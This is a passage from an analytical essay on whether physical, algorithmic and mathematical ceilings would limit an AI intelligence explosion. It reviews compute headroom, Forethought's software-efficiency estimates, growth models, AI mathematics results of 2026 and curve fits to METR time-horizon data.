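If nobody ever found anything better than CMOS, the headroom on Earth would still be 19 orders of magnitude, down from 23. Ho and colleagues calculated that a year-long training run on ideal CMOS chips, using as much energy as the world consumed in 2021, would perform about 10^35 operations, several billion times as many as GPT-4's training took.

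### Learning better than a brain

Most of the headroom that needs no new hardware is in the software row, so the basis for that estimate matters. Davidson revisited it with Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers and assume that its developers train it with about 10^28 operations, 10,000 times the human figure. Because both numbers are uncertain, they put the gap between the AI's learning and a person's at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

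They then list the ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
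| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The first row is the best supported. Experiments with language models suggest that a network learns most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. A brain has around 10^14 connections and, at one piece of data per second, takes in about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. By this rule, it would need about two million times as much. Besiroglu calculated that a network trained with the right ratio of data to connections could match a brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. The range begins at only ten because a brain may follow quite different rules from a language model.

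The other rows are easier to explain than to measure. Someone who becomes an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on it. A connection in the brain can adjust only in response to its neighbours, while a computer can update a whole network at once. People have to pass on what they know in words, but copies of an AI could exchange their internal states directly.

Multiplying the low ends gives a factor of about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some of the gains might overlap, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between machine and human learning gives their final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

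This range describes how much more capable a system could become with the same amount of training. Davidson and Houlden do not suggest that a pocket calculator could run a human-level mind. They acknowledge that nobody has seen software gains this large. The largest gain they found was an improvement of 2 orders of magnitude in three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

A critic objected that the paper gave no reason why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or three million, or why the gain from better data should stop at 300. The known physical limits hardly restrict either figure, and the critic worried that readers would mistake the equations and simulations around these guesses for evidence.

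Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range and that the row for a better algorithm, which stands in for everything nobody has thought of, was especially weak. He added warnings to the paper. But he did not accept that the paper contained no evidence. He had asked people with relevant knowledge how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. These interviews could have found no large improvements on the brain, but they found several. For some rows, such as the shortage of data, readers can also see where the number comes from and judge it for themselves.

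Davidson named three rows of that kind: the shortage of data, the share that is relevant and the variation between people. Together they account for 2 to 7 orders of magnitude. The other four rows are closer to pure guesswork and account for another 2 to 7. Leaving out those four would lower the low end of the total from 6 to 4 orders of magnitude, but substantial headroom would remain.

However, the critic is right that no known law puts the top of the range at 16. That figure reflects what the interviewees could imagine and how cautious Davidson and Houlden were. A computer with a finite memory can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, but nobody knows how good it is. The real ceiling could be well above or below 16.

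### A brain on twenty watts

The brain is also a useful benchmark for hardware, because it achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts. At body temperature (310 kelvin), Landauer's bound is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, so 20 watts would allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

The amount of computing the brain does with this power is much less certain. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence and judged that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. Forethought's numbers imply the same rate, since 10^24 operations over 30 years is 10^15 per second. At that rate, the brain would use enough energy for seven million erasures per operation. If an operation needs only ten erasures, the brain's energy use is nearly 6 orders of magnitude above the minimum.

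In the same units, the brain compares with chips like this:

| Machine | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Grace Blackwell GPU, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^12 |
| Human brain, on Carlsmith's figure | 5 × 10^13 |
| Best possible CMOS, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Best possible CMOS, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's bound, 8-bit, ten erasures | 3 × 10^19 |

The brain is about 24 times as efficient as a current GPU, and the best possible CMOS chip would be between 6 and 90 times as efficient as the brain, depending on how precise the brain's operations are.

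Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that the gap between the brain and Landauer's bound is misleading because no practical machine could close it. His reasons are much the same as those of Ho and colleagues. Reliable bits take far more energy than the minimum, and sending signals along wires takes energy too. Given these requirements, he thinks the brain is already close to the practical limit. One reader summarizes his limit for conventional hardware as about 10^-15 joules per operation, or 10^15 operations per joule, which falls between the two CMOS ceilings in the table.

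Cannell was arguing against a scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI not much more intelligent than people rewrites its own code on ordinary GPUs and quickly becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient. He doubted that such gains were possible if the hardware has so little room for improvement. He expects only limited gains from software because he believes the brain's learning methods are good too, but he calls this half of his argument "softer and less quantitative".

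One reply to Cannell was that nobody had claimed rewriting code would change a chip's energy efficiency, so a limit on hardware is no evidence against a scenario about software. This seems right. Cannell's argument then depends on its other half, which he considers weaker and for which the evidence is no better than Forethought's.

Other critics questioned the hardware half of Cannell's argument. His estimate implied that a popular gaming card used at most two or three times the minimum energy its switches and wires needed. But manufacturers run such cards at extreme speeds and voltages to impress buyers. The same chip would be noticeably more efficient if it ran more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with its being so close to the limit.

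The most practical answer was that a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts, because its owners can buy more chips. A Grace Blackwell GPU needs about 480 watts to match Carlsmith's figure for one brain, so a data centre with a gigawatt for its chips could run the equivalent of two million brains without any improvement in efficiency. Cannell replied in 2023 that this takes time and money, and that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end GPUs in a year. The point about speed was fair, but three years later OpenAI had trained a single model on more than 100,000 much faster GPUs, and Revell reported that 400,000 more were on the way.

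Much of the disagreement was over which limit each side meant. Cannell's critics pointed to reversible computing, optical connections and large masses of living brain tissue, none of which his limit covers. He agreed that it covers only conventional computers, and he has speculated about what reversible ones might do in the far future. He compared himself to someone who calculates that a planned nuclear test will not ignite the atmosphere and does not also need to prove that no future technology could.

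## Whether a bound on computation is a bound on intelligence

The estimates so far concern computing power and the efficiency of the software that uses it. More of either does not always make a machine more intelligent. A perfect tic-tac-toe player needs to know the right move in fewer than 6,000 positions, and a computer a billion times faster cannot play any better. If intelligence in general is like this, it could level off while computing is still far from its physical limits.

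### The best possible agent

Hutter takes this possibility seriously because of a definition of intelligence that he developed with the computer scientist Shane Legg: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, imagine placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate and scoring it from 0 to 1 in each. Simpler environments count for more. The intelligence of agent π is then

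Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all these environments, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

The weights add up to at most 1 and no single score exceeds 1, so no agent's total can exceed 1. The agent with the highest total is called AIXI. It would need infinite computing power, so real machines could keep getting closer to it but never match it. Hutter says that, taken at face value, this rules out an intelligence explosion.

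Hutter illustrates the idea with games. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, any decent learner would soon play perfectly and could improve no further. Researchers have now worked out perfect play for checkers too, as Yampolskiy (2017) notes in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a computer that does this for chess, but probably not for Go. In practice, chess programs can keep improving without ever playing perfectly.

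Suppose that a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily with time, so that I = t, and reaches perfect play at t = 1. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I) instead, a score of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the score at t = 1 is infinite. The change of scale produces a singularity, even though the program plays the same moves. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a perfect player is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, rather than infinitely more intelligent.

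The rescaled number sometimes measures something real. If I is the share of tasks that a system gets right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks it attempts for each failure. Engineers often use measures like this. Ord points out that the time between failures can go to infinity while reliability only reaches 100 percent, which is neither impossible nor paradoxical. A bounded score can also hide differences that matter. Hutter suggests that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives, much as a split second decides a race.

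Υ cannot exceed 1 in any universe, because Legg and Hutter defined it as an average of scores that cannot exceed 1. This bound does not show how far below it people are. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out.

### How much room there is above people

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that we shouldn't assume intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Besides physical limits, he mentions limits that emerge from complexity. Across primate species, for example, brain size correlates with social group size, which suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence may have similar limits. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are near them, but little reason to think that they must be far above us either. He still expected machines to overtake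 people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that runaway exponential growth in their intelligence would follow.

Yampolskiy replies that the limits surely exist but may be too far away for any machine to reach in practice, in which case they would make no observable difference. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate how far away they are, and he accepts that the question is open.

Chalmers makes the better argument for a distant ceiling, which is that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper limit of intelligence just recently. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he adds a point from one of his critics, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, that it would be odd if the least intelligence needed to build a civilisation were also the most that is possible. Humans are the first species on Earth to have built one, so they are probably not far above that minimum. Greater intelligence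 than ours is therefore likely to be possible, but these arguments don't show whether the limit is slightly or vastly higher.

Even if there turned out to be little room above human intelligence, machines could still be faster and more numerous than people. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, which is about 160 million times as fast. He thinks the gap between that being and us would be at least as large as the gap between people and dogs.

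Walsh objects to arguments from speed on the grounds that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This applies less well to a machine that starts with human abilities, since it would be speeding up work that people can already do. Hutter's worry about speed seems more serious. If an agent thinks faster while the world around it runs at the same speed, it gets less new information for each thought, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking about the same facts.

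### Gains that shrink

Intelligence can also have a ceiling for reasons that have nothing to do with physics. One example is Chalmers's series of gains that start at 10 percent and keep halving:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

After three generations the level is already 1.18, and all later generations together add only another 2.5 percent. The product has a limit because 1 + x is less than e^x when x is positive. The gains sum to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, so the product stays below e^0.2, or about 1.22. Unlimited computing power would not raise this limit unless it changed the gains. Walsh gives a similar example, in which each improvement is half the size of the last and the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence.

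Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The sum of the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, eventually passes every finite number even though its terms shrink towards zero. If the gains in Chalmers's example followed this pattern (10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), there would be no ceiling.

However, such growth would be extremely slow. The machines would need about 620 generations to double their intelligence and about six billion to raise it tenfold. With a new generation every week, the doubling would take 12 years and the tenfold increase more than 100 million years. In practice, how quickly the gains shrink matters more than whether the series has a limit.

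McDermott raised the converging series as an objection to Chalmers, who replied that his argument already excludes it. Chalmers had defined each new generation as more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount, and steps of a fixed size add up without limit. This answers the mathematical point but leaves open whether each machine could produce a successor that much better. Chalmers thinks, on the whole, that it could. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

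Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls this a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, and admits he has no conclusive argument that intelligence far above the human level is possible.

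### Hard problems and small advantages

One reason to expect diminishing returns is that many problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare. With 20 cities, he has about 61 quadrillion. Walsh argues that even exponential improvement in machines can't keep up with this kind of growth in difficulty, and that there are some problems no computer can solve.

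According to a blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, designing intelligent machines very plausibly has the same kind of diminishing returns as chess. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it will have grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

The writer Ramez Naam imagined that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence, so intelligence would fall from one generation to the next.

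Gwern, who writes about AI and statistics, answers this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's AI could copy itself, producing a successor at 100 percent of its own level with almost no effort. Naam's calculations also hold computing power fixed, but a capable AI could acquire more. Even if difficulty rises steeply, doublings might then continue, with each requiring more resources than the last.

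Gwern mainly argues that getting from "most interesting problems are hard" to "a more intelligent machine would have only a small effect on the world" takes several weak steps. One weakness is that complexity theory usually deals with exact answers to the worst cases. In practice, people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. The theory also ignores how fast a particular machine runs. Two agents can face the same steep rise in difficulty while one works a thousand times faster.

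Another weak step is assuming that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly better result. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, against a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. Chess is a hard problem for both of them, but the rating formula still gives Komodo about 94 percent of the points in games between them. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

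A person has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but people still went to the Moon and remade much of the planet.

These replies work well against the idea that hard problems would keep machines roughly level with people, but less well as a case for continued growth, because a chess program can be unbeatable while hardly improving. Chess is also a contest, so any reliable edge is enough to win, whereas a slightly more accurate weather forecast may be only slightly more useful.

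### Exponential inputs, linear results

Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of how computing power has translated into performance on five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. The computing power applied to each task rose exponentially, but performance rose only linearly. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

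Thorstad also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. He thinks anyone who believes this should explain what they mean by "intelligent", and why that sort of intelligence would make a machine so much better at designing other machines.

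The problem with the chess and Go figures is that both use Elo ratings. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so Komodo's 476-point lead over Carlsen means odds of about 15 to 1. If a program gains 100 points a year, its Elo rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78 percent a year. Ord does not discuss Thorstad here, but his point considerably weakens the two examples.

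It does not affect the other three tasks, which have no Elo ratings, and it does not show that odds of winning are the right measure of intelligence. Ord thinks it may be unclear whether there is any fact about which scale is natural. Thorstad is right that effective compute and intelligence are different, and that growth in one does not establish equal growth in the other. But a straight line on a logarithmic scale is poor evidence that progress has been slow.

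Changing the scale of a measure of intelligence cannot change how it ranks systems. Whether a machine is better than every human at a given task therefore has the same answer on any sensible scale, which makes it a more useful question than whether the curve is straight.

### Six places to stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that an intelligence explosion could run into:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose an unfair game or fail to predict a chaotic system.
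2. **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to the others would be slow.
3. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows.
4. **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some other design would.
5. **Training data.** Existing data leaves out a lot of what people know, especially what they can't easily put into words.
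6. **Earlier limits.** The first AI in the series may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of the other ceilings.

The physical bounds on computation mainly concern the second and third of these. More computing power would not necessarily let a machine overcome the rest.

Much recent AI progress comes from training systems on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord suspects that where no such check exists, performance may level off even with unlimited effective compute. A system could then be superhuman in some fields but remain worse than the best people in others.

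### What mathematics shows about the human level

Mathematics is the field in which answers are easiest to check, and AI passed the human level there in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the news in mid-2025 was that AI systems could match the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, which has deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for 167 years.

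The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

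If the best human mathematicians were already at the ceiling of intelligence, a machine should not have been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis before them. One could object that the machine was only faster and more patient than people, not more intelligent, and the proof fits that description quite well. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

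The results that OpenAI released in October are harder to explain by volume of work. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems and fully solved 63 percent of those. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through many cases.

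Speed may still have helped a great deal. By the same rough estimate, the model produced between 1 million and 20 million tokens, or fragments of words, for each result. A person writing 5,000 words a day would need between five months and eight years to produce that much text. Hutter warned that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, and the mathematical results of 2026 do not separate them. The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to know whether machines can do what no person has managed.

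The model made no reported progress on more than 90 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen for interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. These failures are not evidence that AI ability stops at the human level, because people had not solved the problems either.

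It is unknown how much further mathematical ability can rise, and these results do not settle what will happen in fields where checking an answer requires a long experiment or human judgement. In October, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he was sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas would eventually find some. Chalmers had noted long before that an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, might not improve other abilities. He expected enough abilities to be connected for an explosion to be interesting, but called the extent of the connection an open question.

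AI research falls somewhere in between. A computer can immediately measure whether a new program runs faster or scores higher on a test, but it has no equivalent of Lean to check whether the resulting system is more intelligent in general.

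## How growth behaves below a distant ceiling

Suppose the ceiling is a million times the present level. Whether it slows growth now depends on how the growth rate changes as the level approaches the ceiling, and plausible growth laws differ greatly on this.

A calculation from Ord covers all of them. If a quantity at level A grows by f(A) per year, a small step dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up the steps gives the time to climb from a starting level to some higher level B:

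t = ∫ dA/f(A).

A ceiling above B can therefore delay arrival at B only by reducing f somewhere below B.

### Using up a fixed stock

Logistic growth is nearly exponential when the growing quantity, A, is far below its ceiling, K. Its relative growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where k is the rate without a ceiling. In an example where A starts at 1, K is a million, and k is 0.693 per year (the natural logarithm of 2), A would double every year without a ceiling. When A reaches 1,000, its relative growth rate is still 99.9% of k.

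The integral gives the time to reach A, in years:

t = log₂ A + log₂ [(K − 1)/(K − A)].

Without a ceiling, exponential growth would reach A in log₂ A years, so any additional time is the delay caused by the ceiling. Reaching 1,000 takes 9.97 years plus a delay of 0.00144 years, or about half a day.

The delay grows to eight weeks at 100,000 and to a year at 500,000. It depends only on the level reached as a share of the ceiling, so if the ceiling were a billion instead of a million, the delay in reaching 1,000 would be about 45 seconds.

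When a population feeds on a fixed stock, competition barely slows its growth while it uses only a small part of that stock. Rabbits on a fenced field, for example, barely compete when they eat a thousandth of the grass. The supply of energy for chips may be a little like this, since the first solar panels do not make the next ones much harder to place.

### Using up the easy improvements

Gompertz growth, named after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, has a ceiling too, but its relative growth rate falls with the logarithm of the headroom:

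dA/dt = cA ln(K/A).

With the same starting point and ceiling, growth begins at the same rate as before if c × ln(1,000,000) = 0.693, which makes c about 0.05 per year.

If u = ln(K/A) is the headroom on a logarithmic scale, the equation becomes du/dt = −cu, so u shrinks by the same percentage every year. Growing from 1 to 1,000 uses up three of the six orders of magnitude, so u halves, which takes 0.693/c = 13.8 years. The ceiling now adds almost four years instead of half a day.

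| Level reached | No ceiling | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.97 years | 9.97 years | 13.8 years |
| 100,000 | 16.6 years | 16.8 years | 35.7 years |
| 500,000 | 18.9 years | 19.9 years | 59.6 years |

Raising the ceiling shortens the delay, but only slowly. With a ceiling of a trillion, reaching 1,000 takes 11.5 years. With 23 orders of magnitude of headroom, the total that Forethought's estimates give for Earth, it still takes 10.7 years, about eight and a half months longer than with no ceiling. Whether a distant ceiling slows early growth therefore depends on the kind of growth.

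In Gompertz growth, each doubling makes the next one harder. Research may well be like this if people find the easy improvements first, but the slowing should then be visible from the start. By the time A has risen tenfold, after about three and a half years, its doubling time has lengthened from 12 months to more than 14. A long run of steady doublings is therefore evidence against a nearby Gompertz ceiling, but hardly any evidence against a logistic one.

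### Growth that feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion in the strong sense would be faster than either. In hyperbolic growth the relative rate rises with A, and a ceiling can be added in the same way as before:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K).

With k at 0.693 and a start at 1, growth again begins at the rate that would double A in a year. Without a ceiling, A would reach infinity after 1/k = 1.443 years. With one, the time to reach half of it is

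t = [1 − 2/K + ln(K − 1)/K]/k.

A gets halfway to a ceiling of a thousand in 1.450 years, and halfway to a ceiling of a million in 1.443 years. The second time is about two and a half days shorter because the lower ceiling has already begun to slow growth when A is in the hundreds, while growth under the higher ceiling is still speeding up. Under the higher ceiling, A grows from 500 to 500,000 in about a day.

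So if growth is hyperbolic, the height of the ceiling determines how far the explosion goes but has almost no effect on when it comes. Ord points out that a hyperbola may be a good model even if it fits for only a short time, because it may still fit over a very large range of capabilities.

A Gompertz-style brake would change this only slightly. With a ceiling of a million, A reaches 1,000 about six weeks later if ln(K/A)/ln K replaces the logistic factor (1 − A/K). The delay is short because hyperbolic growth spends most of its time at low levels, where neither brake slows it much.

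However, the end of the curve is not believable. Halfway to the ceiling of a million, A would double every two minutes, but a round of research takes some minimum time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known model of this type in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further gain requires. As Thorstad reports the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. All growth beyond the thousandfold level happens in the last tenth of a month, or about three days, so a ceiling at a million times the starting level would mainly affect those three days.

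Thorstad objects to the growth law. He points out that at 2 percent a year, a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it would take 20. Bostrom has to assume that growth keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad thinks such a strong assumption requires a correspondingly strong argument. He is right that the growth law is what needs defending, because a lower exponent on A in Bostrom's equation would completely change its forecast, while adding a ceiling barely changes it.

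### A simulation in which returns run out

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought doesn't assume that growth accelerates. It starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's supply of chips then stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software.

The most important number is r, the returns to research. When the total research effort to date doubles, software doubles r times. Better software also means more AI labour, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Each doubling of software takes

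2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The number p measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden's median for it is 0.3, which means that twice as much labour raises the pace by 23 percent.

If r is 1.2, their median estimate, each doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the last. If r is 0.6, each takes 15 percent longer than the last, and if r is 0.12, each takes more than four times as long.

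The ceiling affects growth through r, which falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Growth accelerates only while r is above 1. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, and growth slows from then on. As in Gompertz growth, the slowdown depends on the share of those doublings already used up.

Suppose the ceiling is 36 doublings away, or about 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of the range of 6 to 16. Forethought measures software by the number of extra AI copies it would be worth, which gives more doublings for the same distance. In those units, software has recently doubled every three months. The median guess is that full automation makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days.

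Progress then accelerates for only six doublings and peaks 14 percent above its initial pace. If the ceiling were twice as many doublings away, the peak would be 27 percent above the initial pace. Yet software completes half the doublings to the ceiling, an improvement of more than 250,000 times, in about seven months. It completes 23 doublings in the first year, compared with four a year before automation. Almost all of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, rather than from the feedback that follows.

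The full simulation draws each number at random from a range. The initial speed-up runs from 2 to 32 times, and r from 0.4 to 3.6. It compares software progress after automation with recent AI progress as a whole, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software, so six years of software progress count as three years of AI progress. It gives these probabilities:

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
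|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take no more than one significant figure seriously. For comparison, they note that it took three years to go from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and three more to reach OpenAI's o3.

The three-year result depends mostly on the initial speed-up. Returns only have to stay high enough that progress does not fade before the three years are done. The ten-year result depends much more on how returns change as software improves. It requires a ceiling more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns that stay favourable until software gets close to it.

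If r stayed at 1.2 throughout, the 36 doublings in the example would take about eight months, and the last would be more than three times as fast as the first. Davidson and Houlden say in an appendix that their assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen far below the ceiling, perhaps because further gains would need enormous experiments, or they might hardly change until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

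The same assumption helped to set the starting value of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden began with 1.4, from research on computer vision. They raised it to 4, because better training also makes AI more capable and because developers keep improving models after the main training. Then they lowered it to 1.7, because the company in the simulation has a fixed supply of chips. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns that will already have fallen by 2030 on the way to the ceiling. Without that last cut, acceleration would last for 41 percent of the doublings instead of 17 percent.

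In one variation, allowing for the time needed to train each new model made almost no difference. Another, in which automation arrives gradually, raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 17 to 32 percent. But it also started with returns of 1.7 and a ceiling three orders of magnitude further away, so gradual automation may not be the reason for the increase.

Thirty years of progress in one year is not likely in any of the versions. It would take about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, or a radically different kind of AI. At the other extreme, according to Forethought, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude.

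### When a ceiling becomes visible

If growth is logistic, the record of past growth gives little indication of where the ceiling is until late in the process, which makes it harder to choose between these models. Let x be the share of the ceiling that growth has reached. An exponential curve with the same beginning is then higher than the logistic curve by a fraction x/(1 − x), which is 0.1 percent at a thousandth of the ceiling. If measurements are accurate only to within 10 percent, nobody can tell the two curves apart until growth has passed 9 percent of the ceiling. The halfway point is then only about two and a half doublings away, wherever the ceiling is.

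Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the exponential growth rate is known exactly. In practice, people estimate the rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate can hide the start of the bend.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis tries to get around this problem in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He uses the same comparison and judges the curves clearly different once they are 15 percent apart. Growth has then reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so it can rise by a factor of only about seven. He adds that nothing below a tenth of its final size can have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its full height may still be eaten by rabbits. By this reasoning, if computing is already transforming society, it must be near its ceiling. In his examples (oil production in the United States, Moore's law and world population), the ceiling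 is at most 14 times the level at which the growth began to matter.

This argument is circular. How much a technology affects people depends on what it can do now, and a ceiling nobody has reached has no influence on that. Modis's examples do not help, because in each case he had either seen the curve bend or assumed it soon would.

His forecast for chips shows the danger. He required the curve to level off by the late 2020s, which he considered conservative, rather than finding the ceiling in the data. The forecast therefore allowed less than an eightfold increase in transistors per processor. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, while the best chips of 2022 had 114 billion, nearly 40 times as many.

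Modis also expected internet use to stop at 72 percent of the population in the United States and not much above 67 percent in the European Union. He thought it would level off at 33 percent in the rest of the world within ten years, then rise again once poorer countries had the infrastructure. Well over 80 percent of Americans are now online, as are most people in the world. Growth slowed, as he predicted, but at a higher level than he had calculated.

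Modis has applied the same method to history as a whole by dating the major milestones and fitting a curve to the gaps between them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he looks back at his 2002 forecast and notes that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but says there were none. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, and Modis (2024) expects another around 2078. These results depend heavily on what he counts as a milestone. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances including AI, but by 2026 his list of past milestones already ran from fire to AI. Modis (2026) still concludes that novelty may soon begin to slow.

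The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book Modis was answering, accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Modis replies that the whole series follows a larger S-curve. They can both be right, but data from one technology, such as vacuum tubes, can at best show that technology's ceiling.

### Fitting curves to AI progress

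In 2026 researchers had much the same argument about AI. The data came from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the software tasks AI can do. A system's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing. GPT-4's is about four minutes. METR had found that the horizon of the best systems doubled every seven months from 2019, and estimates of the more recent doubling time are close to four months.

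*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to data on 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025. By the paper's measure, the S-curve has an error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because it squares the error in the horizon itself, so a 10 percent miss on a three-hour horizon counts about 2,000 times as much as a 10 percent miss on GPT-4's four minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, where both misses count the same. The S-curve was chosen to do well on the first measure, so it mostly had to match the last few models. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed turning point.

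Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they had very little data, which they used both to fit and to test their curves. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The version accepted by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

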